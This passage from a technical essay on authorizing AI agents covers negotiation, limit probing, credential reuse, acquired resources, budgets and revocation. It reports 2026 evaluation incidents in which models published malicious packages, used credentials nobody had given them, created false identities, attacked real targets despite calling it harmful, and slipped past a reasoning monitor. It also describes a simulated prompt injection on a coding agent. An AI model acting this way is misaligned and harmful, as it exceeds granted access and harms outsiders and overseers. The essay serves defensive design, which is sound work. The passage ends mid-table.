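|---|---|---|---|
| MCP step-up | scopes | new authorization | part of an optional specification |
| Rich Authorization Requests | detailed terms | new authorization | published standard |
| GNAP | detailed terms | edits the open request | published standard |
| AAuth | terms described by the resource, and a justification | replaces the request during questioning | individual draft |

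None of the four defines a ceiling like the one in the treasury example, but a deployer can add one to any of them in the server that issues tokens.

### Trust negotiation and agreements between agents

Starting around 2000, researchers studied a more symmetrical exchange called automated trust negotiation. They wanted two strangers on the internet to be able to trust each other enough for a transaction without creating accounts with each other. Each side holds signed credentials, and each credential has its own rule about who may see it.

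Suppose the rates belonged to an outside bank. The bank's service requires proof that the assistant acts for a corporate client. The assistant has a credential that proves this, but the credential also contains the firm's account number, so the firm lets only licensed banks see it. The bank shows its licence, the assistant shows the client credential, and the bank grants access. If the bank would show its licence only to proven clients, neither side could go first and the negotiation would fail.

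Researchers developed different strategies for such exchanges. In an eager strategy, each side shows every credential whose rule is satisfied, which is quick but discloses more than necessary. In a more selective strategy, the two sides first exchange requirements to find out which credentials they need, but the requirements themselves can reveal sensitive information.

This work is still relevant to agents because it treats a request as a disclosure. It also relies on statements signed by third parties, whereas many proposals for agents let the agent give its own explanation. Trust negotiation doesn't replace a task-specific grant, because a signed credential can show that the assistant works for a client but not that today's task needs the rates.

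*Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) is mainly about how an agent chooses a partner. The agent searches a directory for other agents that can do a job, compares their offers with its needs, checks their credentials and agrees on terms such as the level of service. Both sides then sign a commitment, with an audit trail for disputes. The finance assistant could use this protocol to choose between two currency agents, one faster and one more precise.

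"Capability" here means something an agent can do. The chosen currency agent would still have no access to the ledger. The assistant would have to give that agent part of its own grant, and if the grant doesn't allow delegation, the two agents can't authorize access by agreeing to it between themselves.

### Requests and refusals reveal information

A request reveals what the agent is working on. If the assistant asks for Polish exchange rates "to value the company we plan to buy", treasury's staff learn of the purchase. The simplest remedy is to send each party only what it needs. Treasury needs to know the table, the operation and the duration, but the purpose can be shared only with people entitled to know about the purchase. AAuth partly supports this, since its tokens carry the mission's fingerprint and the person server keeps the mission's text. But the person server then accumulates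 a detailed record of everyone's work, and Hardt's April draft acknowledges that such a server is a high-value target.

Answers can also reveal information. If the assistant requests a table called "planned acquisitions" and the database returns "forbidden" instead of "not found", the assistant learns that the table exists. Hardt requires person servers to give the same response, with the same timing, whether a mission doesn't exist or belongs to another agent. A database could do the same for missing and forbidden tables.

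Vague refusals make negotiation harder, however, because an honest agent needs to know what smaller request would succeed. Parkinson and colleagues want each refusal to include its cause and any cheaper alternative. They recognize that a manipulated agent could use visible prices to identify sensitive resources, so they suggest showing broad price bands instead of exact prices. Nobody has tested whether bands would hide enough from an attacker while still helping the agent plan. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to give detailed reasons only for resources the agent already knows about.

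### An agent can keep asking

An agent can find a limit by asking repeatedly. If the longest permitted duration is a whole number of minutes between one minute and a day, the agent can find it exactly within 11 yes-or-no requests, since each answer can halve the remaining range and 2¹¹ is more than 1,440, the number of minutes in a day. If the system always counter-offers with the maximum, the agent learns it in one request.

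An agent can do little harm by discovering a duration limit if software enforces it, but a limit that works only while the agent doesn't know it is weak. The greater danger is that repeated requests will eventually be approved by mistake. If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in ten, and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

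Structured requests let software recognize a repeat. If a new request names the same operation and resource as a refused one, the system can return the earlier refusal without asking anyone, even if the explanation is different. An authorized person could reopen the request if the facts change. MCP's limit on retries is weaker protection because it is a recommendation to the client, which an attacker may have influenced.

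Parkinson and colleagues would also make repeated requests more expensive. In elastic least privilege, where an agent pays for additional permissions from a budget, the price of a new request is multiplied by

*h* = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−*m*/*T*)

where the sum covers all earlier requests, including refused ones, and *m* is the number of minutes since each. With their sample values of λ = 0.25 and *T* = 30 minutes, and one request a minute, the multiplier is 1.24 for the second request, 1.94 for the fifth and 3.01 for the tenth. It falls again when the agent stops asking.

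They illustrate this with a simulated attack on a coding agent. While summarizing public reports of software problems, the agent reads a planted instruction and starts requesting access to one private code repository a minute. Its budget covers eight. The system combines the ninth request and the next 21 into a single question for the owner. About ten minutes after the ninth request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. Despite the prices, it could read each one for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling prevented it from publishing their contents, because it forbids combining private data, untrusted text and public writing.

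The simulation uses values chosen to show how the model works, so it isn't evidence of how well the prices would work in practice. The scheme also creates a new weakness, since an attacker could make an agent waste its budget, blocking its real work. Parkinson and colleagues leave finding the right settings and studying attacks on the budget to future research.

### The stated purpose may be false

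An agent can easily give a false purpose when it requests access. A manipulated agent can ask for the rates "to convert euro entries" and then use them for something else, and an honest agent can repeat a false reason it read in an invoice. The stated purpose doesn't restrict what the agent does with the data once it has access, so restricting that use requires controls on where the data may go.

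AAuth requires the approval screen to distinguish the resource's statements from the agent's, and to attribute the justification to the agent. If the resource has described the same operation, the person server may not decide on the agent's statements alone. Parkinson and colleagues go further and recommend building the explanation from facts the credential issuer already holds, such as the task, the permissions requested and what the session has accessed. They also propose a user study to compare how often people approve malicious requests when requests are grouped and explained with how often they do so when prompted individually. Without such a study, it isn't clear that labels would change many decisions, particularly for people who approve prompts without reading them.

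An approver can ask whether the agent's offer would still be acceptable if its stated purpose were false. Ten minutes of read access to ordinary exchange rates would be acceptable, but access to clients' bank details "to check a transfer" would not, because its safety depends almost entirely on the agent's explanation. In the second case, the approver should verify the purpose with the accountant through a channel the agent doesn't control, or refuse the request.

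### Some systems should forbid it

The critical-infrastructure system built by Microsoft engineers bars agents from starting the most sensitive requests, and Cloudflare's model doesn't let an agent widen its access during a run. For the requests they block, both avoid the problems described in the last three subsections.

A ceiling addresses part of this concern by preventing the worst outcomes. But an approver can still make a serious mistake below it, and granting access only briefly may not help. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can take seconds, so permissions whose misuse can't be undone should be forbidden or require approval for each use. Zhang and Zhang's proof has the same limitation, since it shows that effects stay below the ceiling but not that they are what the user wanted.

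A ban can cover only some of an agent's requests. The firm could let the assistant negotiate for exchange rates while refusing every request that involves payments. Banning payment requests would be less disruptive, since people can pay an urgent invoice without the assistant, whereas a ban on requesting rates would leave the summary unfinished whenever a new currency appeared in the ledger. For systems such as cloud networks, it is harder to weigh a ban against negotiation. The drawbacks of the Microsoft ban are unknown, but nobody has shown that agents could request such access safely, so forbidding it is the more cautious choice for now.

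## Contain access that the agent gains by itself

An agent can gain access without asking, so banning requests doesn't stop its authority from growing. Suppose someone in the accountant's office saved the bank login in a file that the finance assistant is allowed to read. The assistant's policy doesn't let it pay invoices, but it can use that login to pay them as the accountant. The assistant is then at Level 1 for the bank account, regardless of its policy.

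Authority can grow without a decision to widen it in four main ways:

| Route | Definition | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Found credentials | The agent uses a key or login that nobody gave it. | The service's login check, because the credential is genuine |
| Combined steps | Permitted actions together produce an effect that nobody allowed. | A check that considers one call at a time |
| Acquired resources | A permitted call returns an account or machine with powers of its own. | The check on the order or payment |
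| Added tools and sub-agents | The agent extends itself after someone has approved it. | The approval of the original setup, and limits that apply to each agent separately |

These routes differ from openly requesting a permission and from privilege creep, in which somebody granted a permission but it stayed usable for too long.

### Found credentials

Most services check whether a credential is valid, not how the caller got it. A gateway that checks the assistant's own token doesn't help if the assistant can contact the bank directly with the accountant's login.

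A credential broker leaves fewer keys for an agent to find, and a container can limit which addresses the agent can contact. Unlike ordinary passwords, some credentials, including GNAP tokens by default, work only with a private key that the rightful holder keeps, so an agent can't use a copied credential without that key.

### Combined steps

Suppose the assistant is allowed to edit the membership list of a group called "Q3 review", and the payroll manager later lets that group read the payroll ledger. The assistant can then add itself to the group and read the ledger. Its permissions allow both steps, because joining the group gives it the group's access.

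Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls attacks of this kind emergent, because the harm comes from a combination of authorized actions. To find such combinations in advance, a team can start with the grant *G* and repeatedly add whatever the current permissions make obtainable:

*R*₀ = *G*

*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ ∪ {permissions obtainable by using those in *R*ᵢ}

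For the assistant, *R*₀ contains reading the Q3 ledger and editing the group list. *R*₁ adds everything the group may read, including payroll. If a payroll file contains a login, *R*₂ adds everything that login gives access to. The process ends when a round adds nothing new. The final set is the assistant's authority within the team's model of its systems.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, define the reach of a grant in a similar way. For protection systems in general, no procedure can decide in every case whether a principal could ever acquire a given right, so they restrict their method to a registered list of ways in which one resource can lead to another. A simpler precaution is to keep agents from editing anything that determines permissions, such as group lists and policy files.

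### Added tools and sub-agents

An agent that can install software can also give itself new tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A policy that forbids certain tools by name doesn't cover a new tool, so blocking it takes a policy that refuses everything unlisted. Even then, the policy only works if calls to the tool pass through the enforcement point, and a script that the agent writes and runs itself may bypass it.

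Sub-agents can also exceed a limit together even when each of them obeys it, like the two agents that each bought the one item a user wanted. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it narrows the access each sub-agent receives but doesn't track their combined actions. Surapani and colleagues also warn that sub-agents may have separate memories and independent credentials, which creates more ways for their authority to drift from what the user delegated.

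### A permitted purchase that returns too much

Zhu and Wang, of the company Accentrust, focus on resources that an agent acquires. In their main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. It places the correct order, but the computer arrives with an administrator credential and can affect systems on the outside network. This can happen without a mistake by the seller, because those powers may be the product's default.

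| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering service | May the agent place this order? | yes |
| Payment | Did the right seller receive the right amount? | yes |
| Budget | Is the total within $20? | yes |
| Delivery | Did the seller supply the product ordered? | yes |
| Activation | May the agent use what arrived? | no |

Better checks on the transaction can't replace the last row. If a read-only machine and one with administrator powers can both produce the same complete record of the order, payment and delivery, any rule that depends only on that record has to treat them alike. It will either admit the dangerous machine or refuse the safe one. Somebody therefore has to inspect the machine that arrived or obtain a reliable limit on what it could be.

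Large cloud providers already handle part of this. AWS separates permission to start a machine from permission to attach a particular role to it, and Google has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want one procedure that also covers credentials, accounts, hosted services and new agents, including free ones.

### From proposal to activation

Their procedure has six steps. For the finance assistant, which might need a rented machine to compare several years of ledgers, it would work as follows:

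1. Propose. The assistant asks for one isolated, read-only machine. A broker checks the request against the grant and records the purpose, the expected machine and who will benefit from it. The resulting permit covers the order only and gives no right to use whatever comes back.
2. Reserve. The broker sets aside the $20, so that the assistant can't spend it twice.
3. Dispatch. The broker checks that the grant is still current, saves the order and sends it with a fixed identifier. If the system crashes, it can repeat the same order without creating a second one.
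4. Quarantine. The machine's credentials go into a vault that the assistant can't open. An order that arrives late goes there too.
5. Resolve. Software asks the provider what the machine can actually do, including its roles, its network access and whether it can create further agents. If the provider leaves a relevant question open, the software assumes a proven worst case or stops.
6. Activate. The broker compares those powers with the grant and with everything the agent and its helpers already hold. It repeats the comparison at the moment of activation in case anything has changed. The assistant then gets a reference to the machine that works only through the broker.

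The machine with administrator powers passes the first four steps. Its powers are found in step 5 and refused in step 6, so it stays in quarantine. The firm has still paid for it, and a person may have to return it or have it reconfigured.

After activation, the broker checks every protected use again and issues a permit for that use alone. In simplified form, the test for activating a resource *x* is

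*D*(*x*) ⊆ *U* and Φ(*H* ∪ {*x*}) = true

Here *D*(*x*) is what the resource can actually do, and *U* is the most that the grant allows for this kind of purchase. *H* is everything already active, and Φ is a rule about the whole collection. The second condition catches cases that the first one misses:

| What arrives | Within *U*? | Collection allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, read-only machine | yes | yes | activated |
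| The same machine with administrator powers | no | – | quarantined |
| A second free helper, when the limit is one | yes | no | quarantined |
| Permission to publish, when the agent can already read sensitive data and may not hold both | yes | no | quarantined |

The third row matters because a budget doesn't limit free resources. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses four names to sign up for four free workers, although its grant allows only one. Zhu and Wang trace each name to its controller and count all of that controller's workers together. Issuing a second grant to the same controller under the same policy doesn't reset the count.

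If the assistant returns a machine and gets its $20 back, the machine's credential may still work, so a refund restores the money but not the right to activate another machine. The broker restores that right only after it has reliable evidence that nobody can use the old machine, or after it has cut off access to it.

### What the tests establish

Zhu and Wang wrote 60 sequences of events, 20 safe and 40 unsafe, covering five classes of resource and 810 events. Their reference implementation accepted every safe sequence and rejected every unsafe one. An independent checker gave the same results and also rejected all 89 deliberately altered records. In another test with Docker, which runs programs in containers, both safe cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container.

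These are good tests of whether the software follows its rules. They don't estimate how often it would fail in use, because the researchers chose the cases. Even if the 40 unsafe sequences were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. The reference system also takes no real outside action when it approves a use, and only records that the use would have gone ahead.

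The proofs rest on eleven assumptions. The most demanding is complete mediation, which means that every order, delivery, activation and protected use has to pass through the broker. If the assistant can register a free account online by itself, the account never enters quarantine. Providers must also give authenticated and sufficiently complete answers about what they have delivered. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of material from five outside sources and found none that supplied everything activation requires, so a deployment would have to combine several.

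The method covers installing a tool only if the tool creates an account, a credential, a resource at a provider or a new principal. An agent that changes itself therefore needs another control.

### Void the credential when the agent changes

Suppose the accountant approves an assistant with three tools and a short set of instructions. A week later, the assistant has installed a fourth tool and rewritten its instructions to save time. It still has the same name and credential, but the accountant never approved this version.

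A credential can name the version as well as the agent. When the firm issues it, software outside the agent computes a fingerprint of the agent's configuration:

*d* = *H*(model version, instructions, tools and their versions, permitted helpers)

where *H* is a function such as SHA-256. The credential carries *d*. At every call, the broker computes the fingerprint again and refuses the call if the two differ. The agent can't be the one to report its fingerprint, because a manipulated agent could go on reporting the old one.

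| Change | Does the fingerprint change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant sends a new message | no | the credential still works |
| The assistant installs a tool | yes | the credential stops working |
| The assistant rewrites its instructions | yes | the credential stops working |
| The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | only if the provider reports a new version | the credential may still work |
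| A false statement enters the assistant's long-term memory | only if the fingerprint covers memory | the credential may still work |

Zhu and Wang prove a related property using epochs, which are version counters for the grant, policy, identity, resource and other parts of the system. When any counter that a permit depends on goes up, the permit can't authorize anything new, and a changed resource has to go through resolution and activation again. Their list doesn't name an agent's instructions or tools, so a firm would have to treat these as part of the agent's identity. An edit that nobody detects also won't advance the counter, so the old permits stay valid. Other work they cite ties tool descriptions to cryptographic identities and detects changes made after authorization.

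Memory is the hardest part to include in the fingerprint. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. A fingerprint that covered all memory would detect the change, but it would also void the credential whenever the agent learned something useful. A reasonable compromise is to include files that the agent treats as instructions and leave out its notes. The notes then count as untrusted data, and the limits on each call have to contain any harm they cause.

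This control also slows updates. If a tool's developer releases a small correction every day, the assistant needs a new credential every day, and whoever issues it may stop reading the changes. The firm could use a standing rule to reissue credentials automatically for changes it has tested, and have a person review new tools or rewritten instructions. The task's ceiling applies in either case, so a changed assistant may behave worse than the approved one but can't get more access than the ceiling allows.

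### What agents did on real systems in 2026

Evidence that agents take these routes comes mainly from tests of their hacking skills. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

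In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

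The agents could do this without breaking a barrier because AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope, but agents acted the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

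In Anthropic's own tests, four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems across seven runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company later found a fourth. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), a misconfiguration had left internet access open in these tests, whereas AISI had allowed it on purpose.

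According to Anthropic's later assessment, the models were told that they had no internet access but not which systems were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 registered an account with a public software repository and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them, which nobody had given it, to enter a security company's database.

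In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. In a further case, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that model from the same point, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped only by chance.

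Anthropic also recreated parts of such incidents in simulations. Some tasks had no solution within the stated scope, and others required probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox. Mythos 5 was the most likely of the tested models to overstep. In the simulated hacking exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 overstepped about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

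The gap between what people intended and what the agents could reach was different in each setting:

| Tests | What the agent could reach | What people intended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | the open internet, with filters off | download tools and attack only the simulated network | the network rule didn't limit destinations |
| Anthropic's four incidents | the open internet, by mistake | stay inside a simulation | the isolation described in the prompt didn't exist |
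| Anthropic's simulations | simulated targets outside the stated scope or the sandbox | stay within the limits, even without a solution | the tasks invited a violation by design, to test restraint |

These rates don't apply to office work, because the tests asked models to attack something or gave them an opening. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and there is less evidence from ordinary use. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports that an agent in Australia, asked to book a place in a gym class, broke into the gym's system and removed another person's reservation. This is a second-hand account of a single case, but the user's request was harmless.

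### External limits and the model's own restraint

These incidents bear on how much to rely on authorization outside the model and how much on training the model to respect limits. Surapani and colleagues argue that agent safety depends on more than alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend, and that agents' actions need explicit authorization. AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

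The strongest evidence for relying on external limits comes from AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

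After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will act on its good answers, and reading its reasoning isn't enough either. Models mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the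 behavior reliably.

In the same experiment, the written prohibition still reduced attacks from 100% of samples to 12%. It appeared in a working summary, and a model might give it more weight in the user's instructions. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and newer models overstepped less often in Anthropic's simulations.

Newer models may appear more restrained partly because they more often suspect they are being tested. Opus 5.5 produced no attacks in AISI's replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. Both organizations were also investigating their own tests, and Anthropic was investigating its own models. METR, an independent evaluation group, is due to review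 both sets of incidents.

The main argument for needing both protections is that external limits fail too. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That supports using external limits, but the isolation was itself an external limit, and nobody noticed that it was missing. Only the model's behavior could then keep the test from affecting real companies. Anthropic therefore calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and says Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail.

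UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, but it also treats the alignment failures as worth studying in their own right. Chu's survey includes a proof that a control in one layer of an agent system can't detect an attack confined to another, which gives a theoretical reason to put controls in several layers. For instance, network rules can't detect that a summary sent to a permitted address is false.

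A working enforcement point blocks a forbidden payment every time, however the model reasons. Training makes bad actions less frequent, including ones that no rule anticipated, but it doesn't set a limit on them. If a model overstepped in 3% of tempting situations, and each situation was independent, the chance of at least one violation in 50 such situations would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. External authorization should therefore be the main protection for payments, access to payroll and anything else that nobody can undo. Training matters more for actions that the grant allows, such as what the assistant writes to Alice.

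A simple calculation shows what the combination could add. Suppose a limit is missing in one deployment out of 100, and that the rates of 80% and 30% from Anthropic's simulations describe how often a model takes advantage of an opening:

| | Model that oversteps in 80% of cases | Model that oversteps in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| No external limit | 80% | 30% |
| Limit missing in 1 of 100 deployments | 0.8% | 0.3% |

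The figure of one in 100 is invented. The multiplication also assumes that a missing limit and a model's overstepping are unrelated, but a persistent agent may search for the missing limit. AISI's agents kept looking for other routes when the intended one seemed closed, and repeated runs of the same task give an agent more chances to find a route. A firm should therefore test its limits with a capable agent that is trying to get past them, in an environment with no route to real systems.

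## Keep grants current, limit them jointly and revoke them

Suppose the finance director lets the finance assistant buy one licence for a charting program, through a purchasing service that can do nothing else. An hour later, the assistant's credential is still valid, but another agent may already have bought the licence, an earlier attempt may have gone through without a confirmation, or the director may have withdrawn the grant. Zhou and Zhang point out that the credential alone can't show any of this. The purchasing service also needs a current record of the grant and what agents have done under it.

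### Two agents and one licence

If the assistant gives two sub-agents, A and B, permission to buy one licence each, they can together buy two, as in the earlier example. A shared count doesn't prevent this if the agents check it first and buy afterwards:

| Step | Check, then buy | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sees one purchase left | A reserves it, leaving none |
| 2 | B sees one purchase left | the service refuses B |
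| 3 | A buys | A buys |
| 4 | B buys | – |
| Licences bought | 2 | 1 |

In the last column, the service checks the limit and reduces it in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10 and nothing spent, two agents can each pass their own check and spend 6, for a total of 12. A central ledger that checks the total before each purchase prevents this. Separate quotas that add up to the budget also prevent it, but one agent then can't use what another leaves unspent. A limit of one licence can't be split, so only one sub-agent can hold it.

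When an agent gives part of its quota to another agent, its own remaining quota has to shrink. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for coordinating agents, subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by granting one. Delegated tokens often don't track how much has been spent. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for delegation between agents, a token with a budget of 50 cents only sets the limit, so the software that runs the agents has to enforce the total.

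### A purchase that may have happened

A retry can break the limit again. If A's order times out and A resends it, the seller may fill both orders. A fixed order number prevents this if the seller recognizes repeats. But Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. If A tries a different seller, the old order number no longer connects the two attempts.

Refunding the limit after a timeout causes a related problem, which Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, illustrate with a limit of two. For the licences, it would go like this:

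| Event | Refund after a timeout | Keep the order charged |
|---|---|---|
| B buys a licence | 1 left | 1 left |
| A sends its order | 0 left | 0 left |
| A's confirmation doesn't arrive | 1 left | 0 left, 1 uncertain |
| B asks to buy another | allowed | refused |
| A's first order goes through | 3 bought | 2 bought |

A longer timeout doesn't help, because the software can't distinguish an order that never arrived from one whose confirmation is late. Order numbers don't help either, since B's second purchase is a different order. Returning the extra licence may recover the money, but the agents have still exceeded the limit.

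Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain order charged until the seller confirms it, or proves that it never accepted the order and never will. The firm can also write the amount off permanently. At every moment, the ledger has to satisfy

issued = available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off

The reference implementation stayed within its limit through crashes, repeated messages and lost connections, and the checks caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded after a timeout. The proof assumes that every purchase goes through the gateway, that the seller's reports are reliable, and that the gateway prevents any charge above the reserved maximum. If a seller never answers, part of the budget may stay unusable, which is a fair tradeoff for a firm limit but irritating when the order failed.

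### What revocation can still stop

What the director can stop by withdrawing the grant depends on how far the work has progressed:

| Stage | What revocation does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | blocks it, once the enforcement point has the news | delivery to every enforcement point |
| Waiting in a queue | blocks it only if the service checks again before running it | a check when the action takes effect |
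| Accepted by the seller | blocks a retry, but may not stop the order | cancellation by the seller |
| Data already copied | blocks further reading at the source | deletion, or limits on using the copy |
| Information already disclosed | can't recall it | damage control outside the access system |

Revoking a credential also doesn't erase what an agent remembers. If the assistant has read 50 customer records, they are still in its working memory afterward.

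Stopping the assistant doesn't necessarily stop its work. As Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a cancelled task may already have placed jobs in another company's queue, and a revoked token may have been used to create others that still work. They propose that the issuer first retire the grant so that nobody can extend it, and that every service then install a barrier against actions under it.

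In their tests, a job scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the grant. The barrier blocked the job in the runs that also installed it, including one after a restart. These were scripted cases, so they show how the mechanism works but not how often late effects occur. If a service can't confirm its barrier, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer doesn't change it to a success.

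A delivered revocation may also go unenforced. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a stated period.

Their main experiment used eight gateways and two receivers that each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but 112 of 225 later calls took effect. This share (49.78%) depends on how the researchers divided the calls, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails. When notices reached all the gateways, no calls took effect.

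Another test used an agent that chose its own actions. When one path was blocked, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. When the revocation was delivered normally, the gateways denied all 31 of the agent's later calls. An administrator's screen should therefore show "revoked" only after every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation. A test call at each gateway is a useful further check.

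### Agents with more than one source of authority

Suppose the finance assistant and a treasury assistant have both authorized the same currency agent, which uses a lookup agent. If the accountant withdraws the finance assistant's delegation, should the currency agent stop? Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer that an agent loses authority only if every valid path to it used a withdrawn delegation. In symbols, the agents that lose authority are

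reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*)

where *G* is the graph of delegations, *R* is the set of withdrawn ones, and reach gives the agents that some trusted starting point can still authorize.

| Delegation withdrawn | Revoking everything below it | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Finance assistant to currency agent | currency and lookup agents stop | both continue for treasury |
| Treasury assistant to currency agent | currency and lookup agents stop | both continue for finance |
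| Both at once | currency and lookup agents stop | both stop |

Software can get the last row wrong if it works out the effect of each withdrawal separately and then combines the results. Each withdrawal alone stops nobody, so the combined result would also stop nobody. This shortcut missed at least one agent that should have been stopped in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated graphs.

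Liu and colleagues also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA let the agent continue, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation stopped it. Revoking only within one organization missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority extended to another organization. The researchers designed the workflows, so the counts don't show how common shared agents are in practice.

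VERA treats sources of authority as alternatives, so it needs a different rule when two people must both approve. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. Zhu and Wang require a surviving agent to stop working under the withdrawn grant and switch explicitly to a source of authority that is sufficient without it. The currency agent may keep converting treasury's figures, but it must drop the accountant's unfinished job.

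### Short expiry or active revocation

A credential that expires soon limits the damage without anyone sending a notice, but a fast agent can do a lot before it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated four methods and counted the calls an agent made after losing authority. The simulation measures time in ticks:

| Method | One agent making 100 calls per tick | Ten slower agents, on average |
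|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 6,000 (60-tick lifetime) | 29.9 (120-tick lifetime) |
| Periodic check | 2,400 (every 23 ticks) | 35.3 (every 40 ticks) |
| Active revocation | 500 (5-tick delay) | 14.9 (10-tick delay) |
| Limited number of uses | 50 (50 uses) | 32.3 (60 uses) |

The first column mostly follows from the settings, since an agent that makes 100 calls per tick for 60 ticks makes 6,000 calls. A limit on uses works well there because it doesn't depend on how fast the agent makes calls. Active revocation did best with the slower agents. Expiry looks better in the first column than it should, because the credentials had only 20 ticks left when the revocation came.

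The methods also create different loads. A 50-use credential needs renewal on 2% of calls and a 10-use credential on 10%. Active revocation adds little traffic until someone revokes access, but one offline agent can delay the process if it has to wait for every agent to confirm. A use limit doesn't control which calls an attacker makes, and ten payments could do more damage than thousands of harmless reads.

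If the finance assistant makes a call every five seconds, the choice looks like this:

| Arrangement | Most calls after revocation | Extra requests per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 720 | 1 |
| Five-minute token | 60 | 12 |
| Ten-use token | 10 | 72 |
| Online check on every call | about 0 | 720 |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. It warns that with five-minute tokens, revocation can take longer when the delegation chain is deeper. If no token can expire later than the one it came from, revocation delays should not add up along the chain.

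The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation along chains of offline tokens "largely unsolved" and recommends limiting the number of uses because a revocation notice may arrive late. For the finance assistant, I would combine pushed revocation notices with tokens that expire after five minutes, to limit the damage if a notice is lost, and use single-use permissions for purchases and messages.

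### When the agent changes

A grant can also become outdated because the agent or its task has changed. Binding a credential to the agent's configuration detects some changes, but somebody still has to decide which ones matter. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, from July 2026, Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant list the kinds of change it can survive. They describe six overlapping kinds:

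| What changes | Example for the finance assistant | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
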